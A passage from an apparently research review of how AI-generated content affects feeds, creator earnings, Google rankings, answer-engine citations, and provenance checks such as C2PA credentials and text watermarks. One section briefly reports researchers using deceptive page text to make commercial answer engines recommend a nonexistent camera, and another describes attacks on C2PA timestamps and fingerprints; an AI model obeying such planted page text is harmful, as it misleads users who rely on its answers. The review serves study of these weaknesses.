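Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's tweets by these survey answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The test had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so it can't show what a platform could do with all its posts, but the result is a reason not to treat survey answers as the correct ranking.

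None of this work tested AI-generated content, where surveys would help less because they correct for impulsive clicking but not for false beliefs about where an item came from. A user can see that a tweet is angry and ask for fewer like it, but someone who believes a generated flood picture is a photograph may well ask for more.

### Competing with free generation

Engagement also affects what creators produce, because it determines what they earn. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models a platform where viewers want different versions of the same thing, such as different pictures of a dog playing with a tennis ball. Each creator can make one item. Working by hand costs c and produces the version the creator prefers. Generating an item costs nothing but produces a random draw from the AI model's output. The platform cannot tell handmade items from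 generated ones.

Let p be the demand for one version, or niche, and q the supply. The model assumes that the niche attracts p^α × q^(1−α) likes, shared equally among its items, and that the platform keeps a fraction γ of the revenue. Each item then earns its creator:

Revenue per item = (1 − γ)(p/q)^α

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and determines how quickly crowding reduces revenue. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, an item earns 0.70 when supply equals demand, and a creator whose costs are 0.50 keeps 0.20. If generated items raise supply from p to 4p, each item earns 0.70 × √(1/4) = 0.35, and the creator would lose 0.15 by working by hand. In this model, they switch to AI rather than leave the platform, because a generated item is free to make and always earns something. The platform collects twice as much from the niche as before, because four times as many items each earn half as much.

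Chaimanowong proves that even if creators can switch niches, supply cannot stably match demand in every niche unless the AI model's output already has exactly the same mix as demand. If supply did match demand, every item would earn 0.70 regardless of how it was made. Nobody would pay 0.50 to make one by hand, so everyone would use the AI model, and supply would take on the model's mix, which differs from demand.

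Chaimanowong works through a simple case in which two halves of a market have equal demand, but 90 percent of the AI model's output falls in one of them. The equations can also be solved for the costs and commission used here.

| At equilibrium | Crowded half | Neglected half |
|---|---|---|
| Supply relative to demand | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Revenue per item | 0.55 | 1.11 |
| Profit from a handmade item | 0.05 | 0.61 |

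A generated item earns 0.61 on average, and handmade work matches that only in the neglected half. About 22 percent of creators there, or 11 percent of all creators, still work by hand. Every creator earns more than the 0.20 they earned before AI, but only because everyone can use the free tool. A creator in the crowded half who refused to use it would earn just 0.05. Chaimanowong notes that such a person is likely to be a mainstream creator whose work helped train the AI model. The platform has little reason to intervene, because it loses only 5 percent of its revenue compared with a perfect match.

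### A payment that needs no detector

Chaimanowong proposes that the platform pay a fixed bonus for every item whose revenue reaches a threshold. Generated items cluster in crowded niches, where each earns little, so high revenue indicates a niche that the AI model serves badly. The bonus can encourage handmade work in those niches without an AI detector, which would be unreliable. The platform will also pay it for some generated items in those niches.

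In a simulation with a poorly trained AI model, a bonus raised the platform's profit per viewer from 0.781 to 0.806. A lower threshold increased both revenue and costs, leaving profit at 0.789. The benefit was larger over ten rounds in which each new AI model learned from the previous round's content, with the best bonus tested raising total profit by 8 percent. Without a bonus, the output drifted until most items fell between the two main clusters of taste and appealed to few viewers.

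The simulated platform kept 90 percent of revenue, but the same paper puts the usual share at companies such as Meta and YouTube at 30 to 45 percent. At 30 percent, bonuses would no longer increase the platform's immediate profit in the two-halves example. Paying 0.14 for every item that earns at least 0.99 would raise the share of creators working by hand in the neglected half from 22 to 33 percent, but the bonuses would cost 0.034 and raise the platform's revenue per viewer by only 0.005. Smaller and larger bonuses would lose money too. A platform with an ordinary commission might still pay bonuses for the sake of its creators or of future AI models.

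Other proposals pay creators for the use of their work in AI systems. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, model a platform that shares its AI revenue with creators who let its AI system learn from their work. If nobody else takes part, a creator who makes 40 percent of the platform's content gains from joining only if the platform pays out more than 40 percent of that revenue, while a creator who makes 1 percent will join for slightly more than 1 percent. The most productive creators have the most reason to refuse, because their work would improve an AI system that competes with them. Even a generous payment may not protect human work. In the model of *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026), the platform earns more from AI-generated content than from creators' content, and sells as much AI-generated content as it can without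 driving creators away.

### Who keeps working by hand

An earlier paper, *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024), reaches a different conclusion about who survives. It models attention as a contest in which each creator's share equals their share of all content, adjusted for quality. Someone who makes a tenth of the content gets a tenth of the attention, but only a twentieth once an AI system produces as much as all the human creators combined. The AI system can't replace people entirely because its output depends on how much human work there is to learn from.

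Under mild conditions, a contest between human creators and a separate AI competitor has a single stable outcome, in which people continue to create. When every creator can also switch to AI at no cost, the outcome depends on the market, and with several topics there may be no stable outcome. In one example with two creators, the first switches to AI, and the second responds to the stiffer competition by making less. The AI then has less to learn from, so the first goes back to working by hand, the second switches to AI, and the cycle starts again.

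With a single topic, a stable outcome exists if a further condition holds, and the creators who switch to AI are those with the highest costs. If the number of creators grows much faster than the audience, nearly all of them switch. In simulations, total human output and earnings fell as AI improved, but the few remaining human creators produced and earned more on average than before.

In both models, some people keep working by hand, but they are different people. In Yao and colleagues' model they are the producers with the lowest costs, and in Chaimanowong's they are people who serve tastes that the AI model does not serve well. The difference matters for originals such as investigative reports, which are expensive to produce but hard for AI to generate. In Chaimanowong's model, people can keep producing them if enough readers want them, while Yao and colleagues' model gives them no special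 protection. Yao and colleagues also assume that AI-generated content attracts no new viewers to the platform, which makes competition harsher for people than it might be in practice.

### Evidence from real platforms

The most detailed field study covers Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, followed more than 10 million posts around the launch of the NovelAI image generator in October 2022. The tool was good at single illustrations but bad at comics, which need characters to look the same from panel to panel. By November, about 22 percent of new illustrations on the site were AI-generated, compared with 4 percent of comics. Comic artists could therefore serve as a comparison group for illustrators.

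| Change after the launch, relative to comics | |
|---|---|
| Illustrators' uploads | −10.1% |
| Uploads by illustrators who mostly linked to paid work | −14.3% |
| Uploads by the most productive 1% of illustrators | about −15% |
| Uploads by the least productive half | +7% |
| Bookmarks per illustration | −28.5% to −32.4% |

Bookmarks fell most for illustrations of the franchises that attracted the most AI-generated posts, which supports the view that competition caused the fall. The link between AI posts and uploads was weaker. Some of the measured loss could also come from viewers moving from illustrations to comics, since any gain for comics makes the fall for illustrations look bigger. The increase among the least productive half may mean that AI helped less experienced artists with sketches and details, though the researchers call this speculative.

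AI-generated images gained ground on Pixiv through volume rather than the popularity of individual images. Pixiv requires creators to flag AI-generated posts and shows the flag to viewers. Among recent illustrations by established creators, AI-generated ones received about 63 bookmarks a month and the others about 75. But newcomers who used AI uploaded 15 illustrations a month, while established illustrators uploaded fewer than two. Even a feed that scored each image fairly could fill up with AI-generated ones because there were so many more of them.

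Data from Pixiv only partly support the models. Illustrators most exposed to AI competition made less use of the tags common on AI posts and began drawing a wider range of franchises, much as creators in Chaimanowong's model look for neglected niches. But fewer than 0.5 percent of established creators switched mainly to AI, although the models predict that many would. Most of the others kept drawing but posted somewhat less, while newcomers supplied nearly all the AI-generated work. The data cover only the first six months after the launch, so more may have switched later.

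The evidence from one image marketplace is more favourable, at least for buyers. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) compared sales before and after the platform allowed AI-generated images marked as such. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the number of images for sale soared and the number of human-made ones fell sharply. Buyers chose AI-generated images over human-made ones even though the AI images were labelled, and competition and quality increased. Someone buying a picture for a brochure may care only whether it fits, while a fan on Pixiv may care who drew it. A platform therefore can't assume that people in every market prefer human work.

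Creators also gain sometimes. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, Zhang and Cui (2026) found that Google's AI summaries raised daily comments by 12 percent in Reddit communities the summaries could cite, compared with communities excluded for adult content. Google's later conversational version largely erased that gain for posts about personal experience.

Evidence on income is thinner than evidence on attention. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) found that early data looked more like artists shifting between tasks than immediate harm to their jobs, but it left open the possibility of later changes. Pixiv bookmarks matter to artists partly because they lead to subscriptions and commissions, so a fall in attention could take time to show up in earnings. The Pixiv study did not measure those earnings.

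### When the substitute copies one work

These models describe competition between similar items, not the copying of a particular photograph or article. Chaimanowong's model leaves out quality differences, so a generated item in the right niche is as good as a handmade one. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) allows AI-generated content to be better or worse than human work, but it doesn't connect a generated item to the work it came from either. Viewers in Chaimanowong's model don't care whether a picture is real and can lose only by seeing too little of what they like, so the model can't represent the harm done by the flood picture.

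*Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) models creators whose effort also improves other creators' work through AI tools, which can tempt everyone to do less and rely on the rest. Two common ways of dividing attention, giving it all to the best item or splitting it in proportion to quality, can then fail to produce a stable outcome. The paper proposes fixing each creator's share in advance and multiplying it by the quality of that creator's work, so that helping a competitor no longer reduces one's own reward. But in both of its worked examples, a creator who makes no effort produces nothing of value, even with others' work to draw on, whereas a copying site can republish a finished article with almost no work.

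Copying would completely change Chaimanowong's results, which depend on creators being unable to aim the AI model at a profitable niche without effort. Suppose anyone could see which items earned the most and generate close copies for free. A photographer's picture in the neglected half of the market earns 1.11. If copies quadrupled the supply there, the picture would earn 0.55, well below the 0.99 needed for a bonus, and the photographer would keep 0.05 after costs.

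Copiers would keep moving to whichever niche paid best until every item earned 0.70. Supply would then match demand exactly, which the original model ruled out, and the platform's revenue would reach its maximum. Working by hand would still cost 0.50 and earn no more than copying, so nobody would do it, and there would be nothing new to copy even though the feed performed perfectly on every engagement measure.

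## Generated pages in live search results and AI answers

A generated copy can replace its original only if people see it. Heavily AI-generated pages are common in live Google results but slightly rarer at the top than further down, even though laboratory tests suggest that search models favour them. AI answers differ much more between systems, and some keep citing generated pages that Google has dropped.

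### How often generated pages rank

Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, reports recent figures for Google in *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* (2026). In June 2026, it collected a million pages from the top ten results of 100,000 searches. About 150,000 of those pages were in its database and had enough text for its AI detector, a classifier that estimates how much of a page AI produced.

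| Position in Google | At least 80% AI text | 50–80% AI text | Under 20% AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4% | 8.1% | 55.9% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 9.5% | 53.5% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 10.1% | 53.0% |
| 10 | 11.7% | 9.5% | 51.1% |

In the first three positions, the detector flagged 5.3 percent of pages as fully AI-generated and another 12.5 percent as at least half AI-generated. The shares change gradually from one position to the next, whereas a filter against AI text would probably cause a sharp break.

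Google also indexes generated pages a little less often. In a separate sample with one page per site, it had indexed 49 percent of the pages with little AI text and 40 percent of the pages with at least 80 percent AI text. At those rates, if a quarter of all pages were heavily AI-generated, they would still make up about 21 percent of the index.

Ahrefs concludes that Google punishes bad content and that AI pages are often bad. The study didn't measure quality, so its title is an interpretation. Ryan Law, who wrote up the results with Xibeijia Guan, notes that sites relying on AI may also be newer or have less authority. Someone who publishes a thousand generated articles also usually puts little effort into each one. A correlation between AI text and rank can't show whether the AI text, the site's age, its authority or the lack of effort lowers the rank.

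Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* found that the share of AI-generated articles fell more steeply towards the top of the results. The marketing agency examined articles from the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 searches in June 2025. Its detector flagged 14 percent of them as mostly AI-generated, but only 7 percent of those in first place. For searches that returned both kinds of article, the researchers also picked one of each at random, and the human-written article tended to rank higher. This comparison controls for search topic, but not for the effort put into the articles or the reputation of the sites.

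Detector errors affect these figures more than one might expect. By Graphite's own test, its detector wrongly flags 4.2 percent of human-written articles and misses 0.6 percent of generated ones. If p is the true share of generated articles, then:

Flagged share = 0.994p + 0.042(1 − p)

Correcting for the detector's errors would lower the overall share of generated pages from 14 percent to 10.3 percent, and the share in first place from 7 percent to 2.9 percent. The first-place share would then be less than a third of the overall share, instead of half. This assumes that the detector makes mistakes as often on ranking pages as it did on the test articles.

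Both companies serve customers who want to rank in search, so neither is disinterested. Their results agree on the direction, though, and researchers without that interest have also found generated pages in search results. For *DeGenTWeb* (2026), He, Govindan and colleagues sent 10,000 how-to queries to Bing in 2025 and classified whole sites using 15 pages from each. On test data, their method mislabelled only 0.12 percent of human-written sites. Of the sites it could classify, 13.6 percent were mostly machine-written, and about two-thirds of the queries returned at least one such site in the top 20. The true numbers are probably higher, because the detector misses text from the newest models.

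### What share to expect

Whether these shares are high or low depends on how much of the web is AI-generated. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* estimates that about half of new English-language articles are mostly AI-generated, a share that has barely changed since early 2025. Compared with that, 14 percent is low enough that Google appears to remove most generated articles.

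However, Google ranks old pages as well as new articles. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used 5.1 million pages in many languages, old and new, and corrected for the detectors' errors. It estimated that in August 2026 about 24 percent of all pages a crawler can reach contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The 17.8 percent of top-three pages that Ahrefs flagged as at least half AI-generated is much closer to this figure. The two studies use different detectors and definitions, so the remaining gap could be larger or smaller than it appears. Still, the comparison suggests that Google's results contain a somewhat smaller share of generated pages than the web as a whole, not that Google has kept most of them out.

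### Sources behind AI answers

An answer engine retrieves pages and writes an answer from them, usually with citations. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four answer engines. They could read 19,154 of the cited pages, and the detector Pangram flagged about 16 percent of these as AI-generated. The share was 27.8 percent for Microsoft's Copilot, 14.7 percent for Gemini, 9.4 percent for Perplexity and 7.3 percent for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure seems too low, because it is a share of all the pages ChatGPT cited, including those the researchers couldn't read. If they could read the same proportion of ChatGPT's sources as of the others', its share would be about 10 percent.

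These numbers are hard to reconcile with those in *RAG Collapse*, by Druck and Smith (2026) of Graphite. The study flagged 42.7 percent of ChatGPT's June 2026 references as AI-generated, up from 38.9 percent in January. It used a different detector, GPTZero, and counted mixed human and AI text as generated. But the choice of detector probably isn't the main reason for the discrepancy. Allaham and Diakopoulos tried both detectors on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, and each missed about 30 percent.

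The choice of questions probably explains more of the gap. Most of Druck and Smith's questions were about comparisons, such as the best Twitch streamers or the best restaurants in a city, and marketers write many pages to appear in those answers. For these questions, 45.8 percent of the references were AI-generated, compared with 27.5 percent for more general ones such as how to improve a personal brand. A single figure for "AI answers" is therefore of little use without the list of questions.

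Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the flagged pages by hand and found none that disclosed the use of AI, so the answer engines could not have used labels to avoid these pages.

A low rank in Google also doesn't keep a page out of AI answers, even Google's own. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's ordinary results with the sources of its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the results. On average, only 18 percent of the sources in either list appeared in both. The summaries drew less on popular, government and educational websites. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that nearly 30 percent of the domains cited in the summaries were missing from the first page of results, although the cited domains were on average more credible than those on the page. Only some of the sources ChatGPT cites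 appear in Google's results, according to *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026).

Grossman and colleagues also found that AI Overviews were less likely to use websites that block Google's AI crawler, even though the feature can still access those sites. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite earlier research which found that reputable news sites block such crawlers more often than sites that publish misinformation do. A publisher that blocks the crawler to protect its reporting may therefore lose the citation to a site that has rewritten that reporting.

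### Mass-produced sites and Google's spam policy

Google allows AI-generated content in search, with limits. In its 2023 guidance, which Ahrefs quotes, Google says that AI can help people create useful content but objects to automation whose primary purpose is to manipulate rankings. In March 2024 it added a policy against "scaled content abuse", the mass production of pages to manipulate rankings. Januschewsky explains in *KI-Massencontent* (2026) that the policy applies whether AI, people or both produced the pages. Because the policy concerns purpose and volume, Google can apply it without judging where any single page came from. It would probably not cover a site that copied one article a week.

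Januschewsky, a marketing consultant, also describes an experiment by OtterlyAI, a company that sells a tool for measuring visibility in AI answers. In April 2026 OtterlyAI published about 1,000 AI-generated articles about capybaras on each of two new websites. No one edited them. On one site, every article included a profile of an invented wildlife biologist with 15 years of field experience.

Google showed both sites in its results at first. Capybara-world.com peaked at 2,426 impressions on 5 April, then fell from 1,629 to 15 on 9 April. Capybaraverse.com lasted longer. It reached about 21,700 impressions a week in mid-May and attracted real clicks, but its daily impressions fell from 859 to 85 on 26 June and to single digits the next day. Google's tool for site owners showed no problems with either site. The tool lists penalties that Google's staff impose by hand, which owners can appeal,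 but not automatic demotions.

Meanwhile, AI answers cited capybara-world.com more often each month. OtterlyAI counted 100 citations in April, 845 in May, 1,323 in June and 1,666 in the first 27 days of July. Copilot accounted for 69 percent of the total, and in July it cited the site more often than Wikipedia or Britannica in this category. Claude cited the site 1,005 times. Perplexity cited the two sites often at first, but its citations fell 53 percent from their peak in May to July. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews almost never cited either site. The assistants probably differ because Copilot relies on Bing's index, and Bing never demoted the sites.

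This is a case study of two websites, not a controlled experiment, and the only measurements come from OtterlyAI. The company chose the questions it put to the answer engines, so the counts don't show how many people saw the citations. The invented biologist was meant to test whether signs of expertise help a site survive, but the two sites competed for the same searches, which made the comparison useless. Few people publish about capybaras for money, and a subject with more human competition might have given a different result.

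The timing helps to interpret the Ahrefs figures. Anyone who looked at capybaraverse.com in its tenth week would have concluded that mass-produced content works. A count of Google's results on a given day includes sites like this that Google will soon drop. New ones can replace them, so the share of generated pages can stay stable even if Google removes such sites often. Ahrefs saw no sudden falls in the average impressions of heavily generated pages over several months, but an average over thousands of pages would hide falls at individual sites.

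### Optimising pages for answer engines

Some publishers rewrite pages to make answer engines cite them more often. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviews 45 studies of this practice and how it is measured. The widely repeated claim that rewriting can raise visibility by up to 40 percent comes from an experiment in which a page's share of the answer rose from 19.3 to 27.2 percent. The experiment doesn't show that rewriting helps an engine find a page, because the model received only five pages and the rewritten page was always one of them.

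In the same experiment, when the model was given all five pages, one rewriting method increased the fifth-ranked page's share by 115 percent, while the first-ranked page's share fell by 30 percent. These methods may therefore do little for a publisher who already ranks first and more for a copier further down.

Most methods do poorly in wider tests. In one benchmark, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area brought a significant improvement, and the gains shrank as more publishers used the same method. In another test, which included the earlier step in which the engine searches for pages, rewriting the body of a page made it about 9 percent less likely to appear in the top 20 and reduced its citations by 6 percent. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) also cites a benchmark in which most such methods were ineffective or harmful, while conventional search optimisation still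 worked.

Deliberate deception has produced larger effects. In one study that Martinez reviews, researchers got commercial systems to recommend a nonexistent camera 59.4 percent of the time, up from 34.0 percent. That figure is not a reliable measure of current risk, because the companies have since changed their products and the researchers controlled the pages involved, but the study does show that text on a page can change what an answer engine recommends. None of the 45 studies shows a lasting effect across several platforms on how easily engines find a page.

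### Naver's simulation

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), of the South Korean search company Naver, used a simulation to control what gets published, which studies of the live web can't do. They took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO and collected ten pages for each through Google. They then had GPT-5-nano, a small language model, write 20 articles for each question by combining randomly chosen originals. They told it to act as a search-optimisation specialist and to use distinctive keywords from the original pages.

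The researchers added one synthetic article per question in each of 20 rounds, so each question's pool grew from 10 pages to 30. In every round, either BM25 or a language model chose the top ten pages, and another language model wrote an answer from them.

| Synthetic share of pool | Synthetic share of top ten, BM25 | Synthetic share of top ten, AI ranker | Answer accuracy, BM25 | Answer accuracy, AI ranker |
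|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

In the last round, 30 pages competed for ten places, so an unbiased ranker would have given each page a one-in-three chance. Synthetic pages instead had a 40 percent chance and originals about 20 percent. The gap was widest with the AI ranker after ten rounds, when 76 percent of the synthetic pages reached the top ten, compared with 24 percent of the originals.

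This test does not isolate source bias, because the synthetic pages differed in meaning from the originals. The model wrote each one for a single question, using several pages that Google had already selected. BM25, which only matches words, favoured the synthetic pages about as strongly as the AI ranker did. This suggests that keywords and focus on the question mattered more than style.

In the study, a larger model judged that 66.8 percent of the synthetic pages gave the correct answer, compared with 51.7 percent of the originals. The judge came from the same family as the model that wrote the synthetic pages, which might have biased it in their favour. But the result is plausible even without bias, since an article written to answer a question is more likely to contain the answer than a page written for some other purpose.

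One defence of the rankers is therefore that they worked as intended by putting more correct pages first. This benefits people who read the top result, and a rule that favoured originals would reduce that benefit.

People who read only the AI answer get almost no benefit from the synthetic pages. Those pages were correct 15 percentage points more often, but the accuracy of the answers changed by less than three points in either direction. With 1,000 questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so these changes may be noise. Apparently a few good pages among the ten were enough for the answering model, and the originals already included them. An answer engine could have kept all ten originals with little or no loss of accuracy.

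Yu and colleagues describe the simulated system as "deceptively healthy", because its accuracy stays stable while it loses its human sources. The warning is fair, but they measured only the share of synthetic pages, not how much the pages differed from one another. The simulation also keeps the ten originals in the pool whether or not anyone visits them, while on the real web their publishers might stop writing. The questions had settled answers, too, whereas a model can't combine sources on yesterday's events until someone has reported them.

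### Misleading pages

A second version of the simulation used deliberately misleading synthetic pages. The model wrote fluent, attractive articles without using the originals, then replaced names and numbers with plausible but wrong ones. Only 38.4 percent of these pages gave the correct answer.

The misleading pages ranked much worse than the pages built from originals. When they made up 67 percent of the pool, they filled 19 percent of BM25's top ten and less than 0.1 percent of the AI ranker's. The answering model almost never cited them, although its accuracy with BM25 still fell from 68.2 to 65.6 percent. Yu and colleagues call BM25's result a critical vulnerability. It would be serious for people who read the results themselves, since about two of the top ten pages would be misleading, but that share is still far below the pages' share of the pool.

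The AI ranker's success is hard to interpret because the misleading pages differed from the other versions in two ways. They contained errors, and they lacked the material and keywords of pages that Google had ranked highly. The ranker may have ranked them lower because of the errors or only because they were less relevant. A rewrite of a good original with one number changed would have separated these explanations, and it would have been closer to what a careless copying site produces.

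### Models that retrieve their own writing

Druck and Smith studied what happens when an answer engine finds pages that contain its own earlier answers. They collected the real references that ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews gave for 1,019 questions, and had a language model answer each question ten times. They then prompted the model to turn one or more of those answers into articles, which they added to the sources for the next round. They called these articles self-authored because the same model had supplied both the wording and the substance.

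A set of ten answers counted as collapsed when all ten named the same things or, for more general questions, when they paraphrased one another. By the end, answers had collapsed in 79.6 percent of 1,528 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. About 8 percent already met the definition before the model saw any articles it had written. In a control test without such articles, answers didn't collapse.

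In the most realistic design, self-authored articles had to compete with the originals in a search, and in its main test 77 percent of comparison questions and 75 percent of general ones still collapsed. The result was often arbitrary. For a question about the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten answers at first and in none by the tenth round.

The model's strong preference for self-authored articles seems to explain this. In one group of simulations, it cited 38.9 percent of the self-authored articles it received, compared with 9.4 percent of the AI-generated pages among the original references and 7.4 percent of the human-written ones. The self-authored articles scored higher on several measures of quality, including how directly they answered the question. After adjustment for quality, self-authorship still raised the citation rate by 26 percentage points, while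 being AI-generated had no effect.

Druck and Smith suggest that models prefer their own writing. But the articles a model wrote also agreed with what it would have answered anyway, and the study can't separate these two explanations. A person who asked ChatGPT for the ten best games and wrote them up by hand might produce an article with the same influence, and an AI detector would not flag it. If so, a rule against AI-generated pages would miss part of the problem and remove many pages that don't contribute to it. The relevant test would be whether the article's content derives from the model's earlier answer.

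How often this happens outside simulations is unknown, and nobody can tell how many of the AI-generated pages that ChatGPT cites repeat its own answers. The simulations added no new human-written pages over time, and commercial systems may already filter out near-duplicates.

### Why Google's results look different

In Naver's simulation, generated pages were twice as likely as originals to reach the top ten. In Google's results, they are slightly rarer towards the top. The two findings are compatible because the simulation ranked pages by their text alone, while Google also considers the site a page comes from.

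Links between websites probably account for much of the difference. Visokay and colleagues divided websites into six groups by how many other sites linked to them and how important those sites were. AI text appeared on 11.6 percent of pages in the best-linked group and 27.5 percent in the least-linked one, and differences in language, page length and type of domain explained almost none of this gap. Google has long used links to judge sites, and a search engine that preferred well-linked sites would show fewer generated pages even if it could not recognise AI text.

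AI answers show a similar pattern. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, the 25 most-cited domains received 23.8 percent of all citations but supplied 2.9 percent of the AI-generated sources.

Google also removes some mass-produced sites, as it did with both capybara sites, whereas Naver's simulation removed nothing from its pool. Many generated pages on the live web are probably worse than the simulated ones, which a model assembled from Google's own top results. The live figures therefore don't rule out source bias in Google, since one part of the system could favor generated text while other parts outweigh that preference.

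If this explanation is right, when originals outrank copies in Google, it is mostly because of the reputation of the sites that publish them. That helps a national newspaper more than a witness with a new blog, whose account could rank below a generated rewrite on a better-known site. Even well-known publishers can't rely on their reputation, since a copy on an obscure site outranked WIRED's article about Adobe.

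None of the live studies matched generated pages with their sources, so how often copies outrank their originals is unknown. Ahrefs flagged 5.3 percent of top-three pages as fully AI-generated. Those pages might mostly answer questions that nobody had answered well before, or each might have pushed an original down the list.

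## What signed credentials, watermarks and detectors can tell a ranker

Site reputation doesn't help a witness with a new blog, or a photographer whose picture an unknown account has imitated. To treat such people fairly, a ranking system needs evidence about the item itself. Some files carry content credentials, which are signed records of how they were made. Some AI companies hide a pattern, called a watermark, in the words or pixels their models produce. Where neither exists, an AI detector can estimate from the content alone whether a model made it.

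### What a content credential contains

The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. When a camera, editing program or image generator that follows the standard saves a file, it adds a block of metadata called a manifest. The manifest lists assertions about the file, such as whether someone created or edited it, which software they used, and whether the source was an AI model.

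The software then signs the manifest with a private key and attaches a certificate that links the key to a company or device. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has changed an assertion. The manifest also contains a hash, a short number computed from the file's bytes. The hash ties the manifest to one file, which C2PA calls a hard binding, and it no longer matches if a protected byte changes.

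Hard bindings break easily, because resaving a picture in another format changes its bytes even when it looks the same. The standard also allows soft bindings, which can survive such changes, such as a watermark in the pixels or a fingerprint, a number computed from how the picture looks that stays nearly the same after compression. If a picture arrives without its manifest, software can use either one to look up a copy of the manifest, if someone stored one. Because fingerprints tolerate small changes, they are also less secure. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, warn that an attacker can craft a different picture that matches an existing record. A generated imitation could in principle be linked to the photographer's credentials this way.

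A ranking system can use a credential to identify who signed a file and what they stated. A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed those statements and that the protected parts of the file have not changed since, but not that the statements are true or complete. C2PA doesn't require signers to disclose the use of AI, so a valid credential may omit the fact that matters most to the ranking.

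### Weaknesses in the standard

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, argue that C2PA does not reliably deliver even this limited proof. The specifications' two security claims are that conforming validators, the programs that check credentials, can detect tampering with a credential and can detect changes to certain bits of the file. The researchers add three goals they consider essential: validators should agree with the signing device about the time, agree with one another, and detect changes anywhere in the file. They report that C2PA fails on all five.

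The most damaging problem is that C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional, partly out of concern for privacy. The company that issued a certificate can revoke it if someone misuses the signing key. Adam Horshack demonstrated that a Nikon Z6 III camera could sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the image's signature as valid. Another conforming validator reported it as invalid, but neither result showed that the certificate had been revoked.

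Golaszewski and colleagues also showed, through a mathematical analysis of the protocol, that an attacker can replace a credential's trusted timestamp without detection. When they changed the location recorded in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, a validator displayed the false location without a warning. The phone had left the location outside the protected bytes, which C2PA allows so that people can remove private details later. Credentials can also expire. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

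Some of these failures matter more for ranking than others. A platform that runs its own validator can require a revocation check and ignore unprotected location data, but it can't make the date reliable, so a credential's timestamp is weak evidence of which of two pictures came first. If a ranking system favoured pictures with valid credentials, originals would also lose that advantage as their credentials expired, while a new copy with a fresh signature would have it.

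Version 2.3 of the C2PA specifications and the Pixel 10 Pro include some changes the researchers suggested, but version 2.4, published in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. Credentials could still become reliable enough for some ranking decisions sooner, because moving a picture up one place requires less certainty than using it to convict someone.

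### Counting favoured words

Metadata disappears when someone copies text and pastes it elsewhere. A text watermark survives copying because it consists of the model's choice of words.

The simplest text watermark to explain is the "red-green" method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a favoured list and an unfavoured one, then makes the favoured tokens slightly more likely. The lists change from token to token, so a reader sees nothing odd. Someone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count how many tokens came from the favoured lists.

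If each list contains half the vocabulary, about half the tokens in an unmarked text will be on the favoured list by chance. For a text of n tokens, of which G are on the list, the test is:

z = (G − n/2) / √(n/4)

Suppose 130 of 200 tokens are on the list. The expected number for an unmarked text is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or 7.07, so z = 30/7.07 = 4.24. About one in 75,000 unmarked texts would score this high. In an index with a million unmarked texts of this length, a test with this threshold would wrongly flag about 13.

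With the same 65 percent of tokens on the list, z rises with length, from 2.12 for a text of 50 tokens to 8.49 for one of 800. Editing lowers z, as shortening does. If someone rewrites half of the 200 tokens and the new ones are on the list only by chance, the expected count falls from 130 to 115 and z falls to 2.12, a value that about one unmarked text in 50 would reach. The EU's code of practice on marking AI content also sets a threshold of 200 tokens for text, according to PPC Land.

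Newer watermarking methods avoid making some words more likely than others. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A language model normally chooses between them with a random number. With the watermark, that number comes from the key and the preceding words. Either word can still come up, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind.

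OpenAI's method, textGrain, combines features of the red-green approach with an idea from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), it limits how much of the randomness in the model's choices the watermark may use up, which reduces repetitive text but also makes the mark harder to find. Its detector computes a value Y between 0 and 1 for each token, and adds them up as follows:

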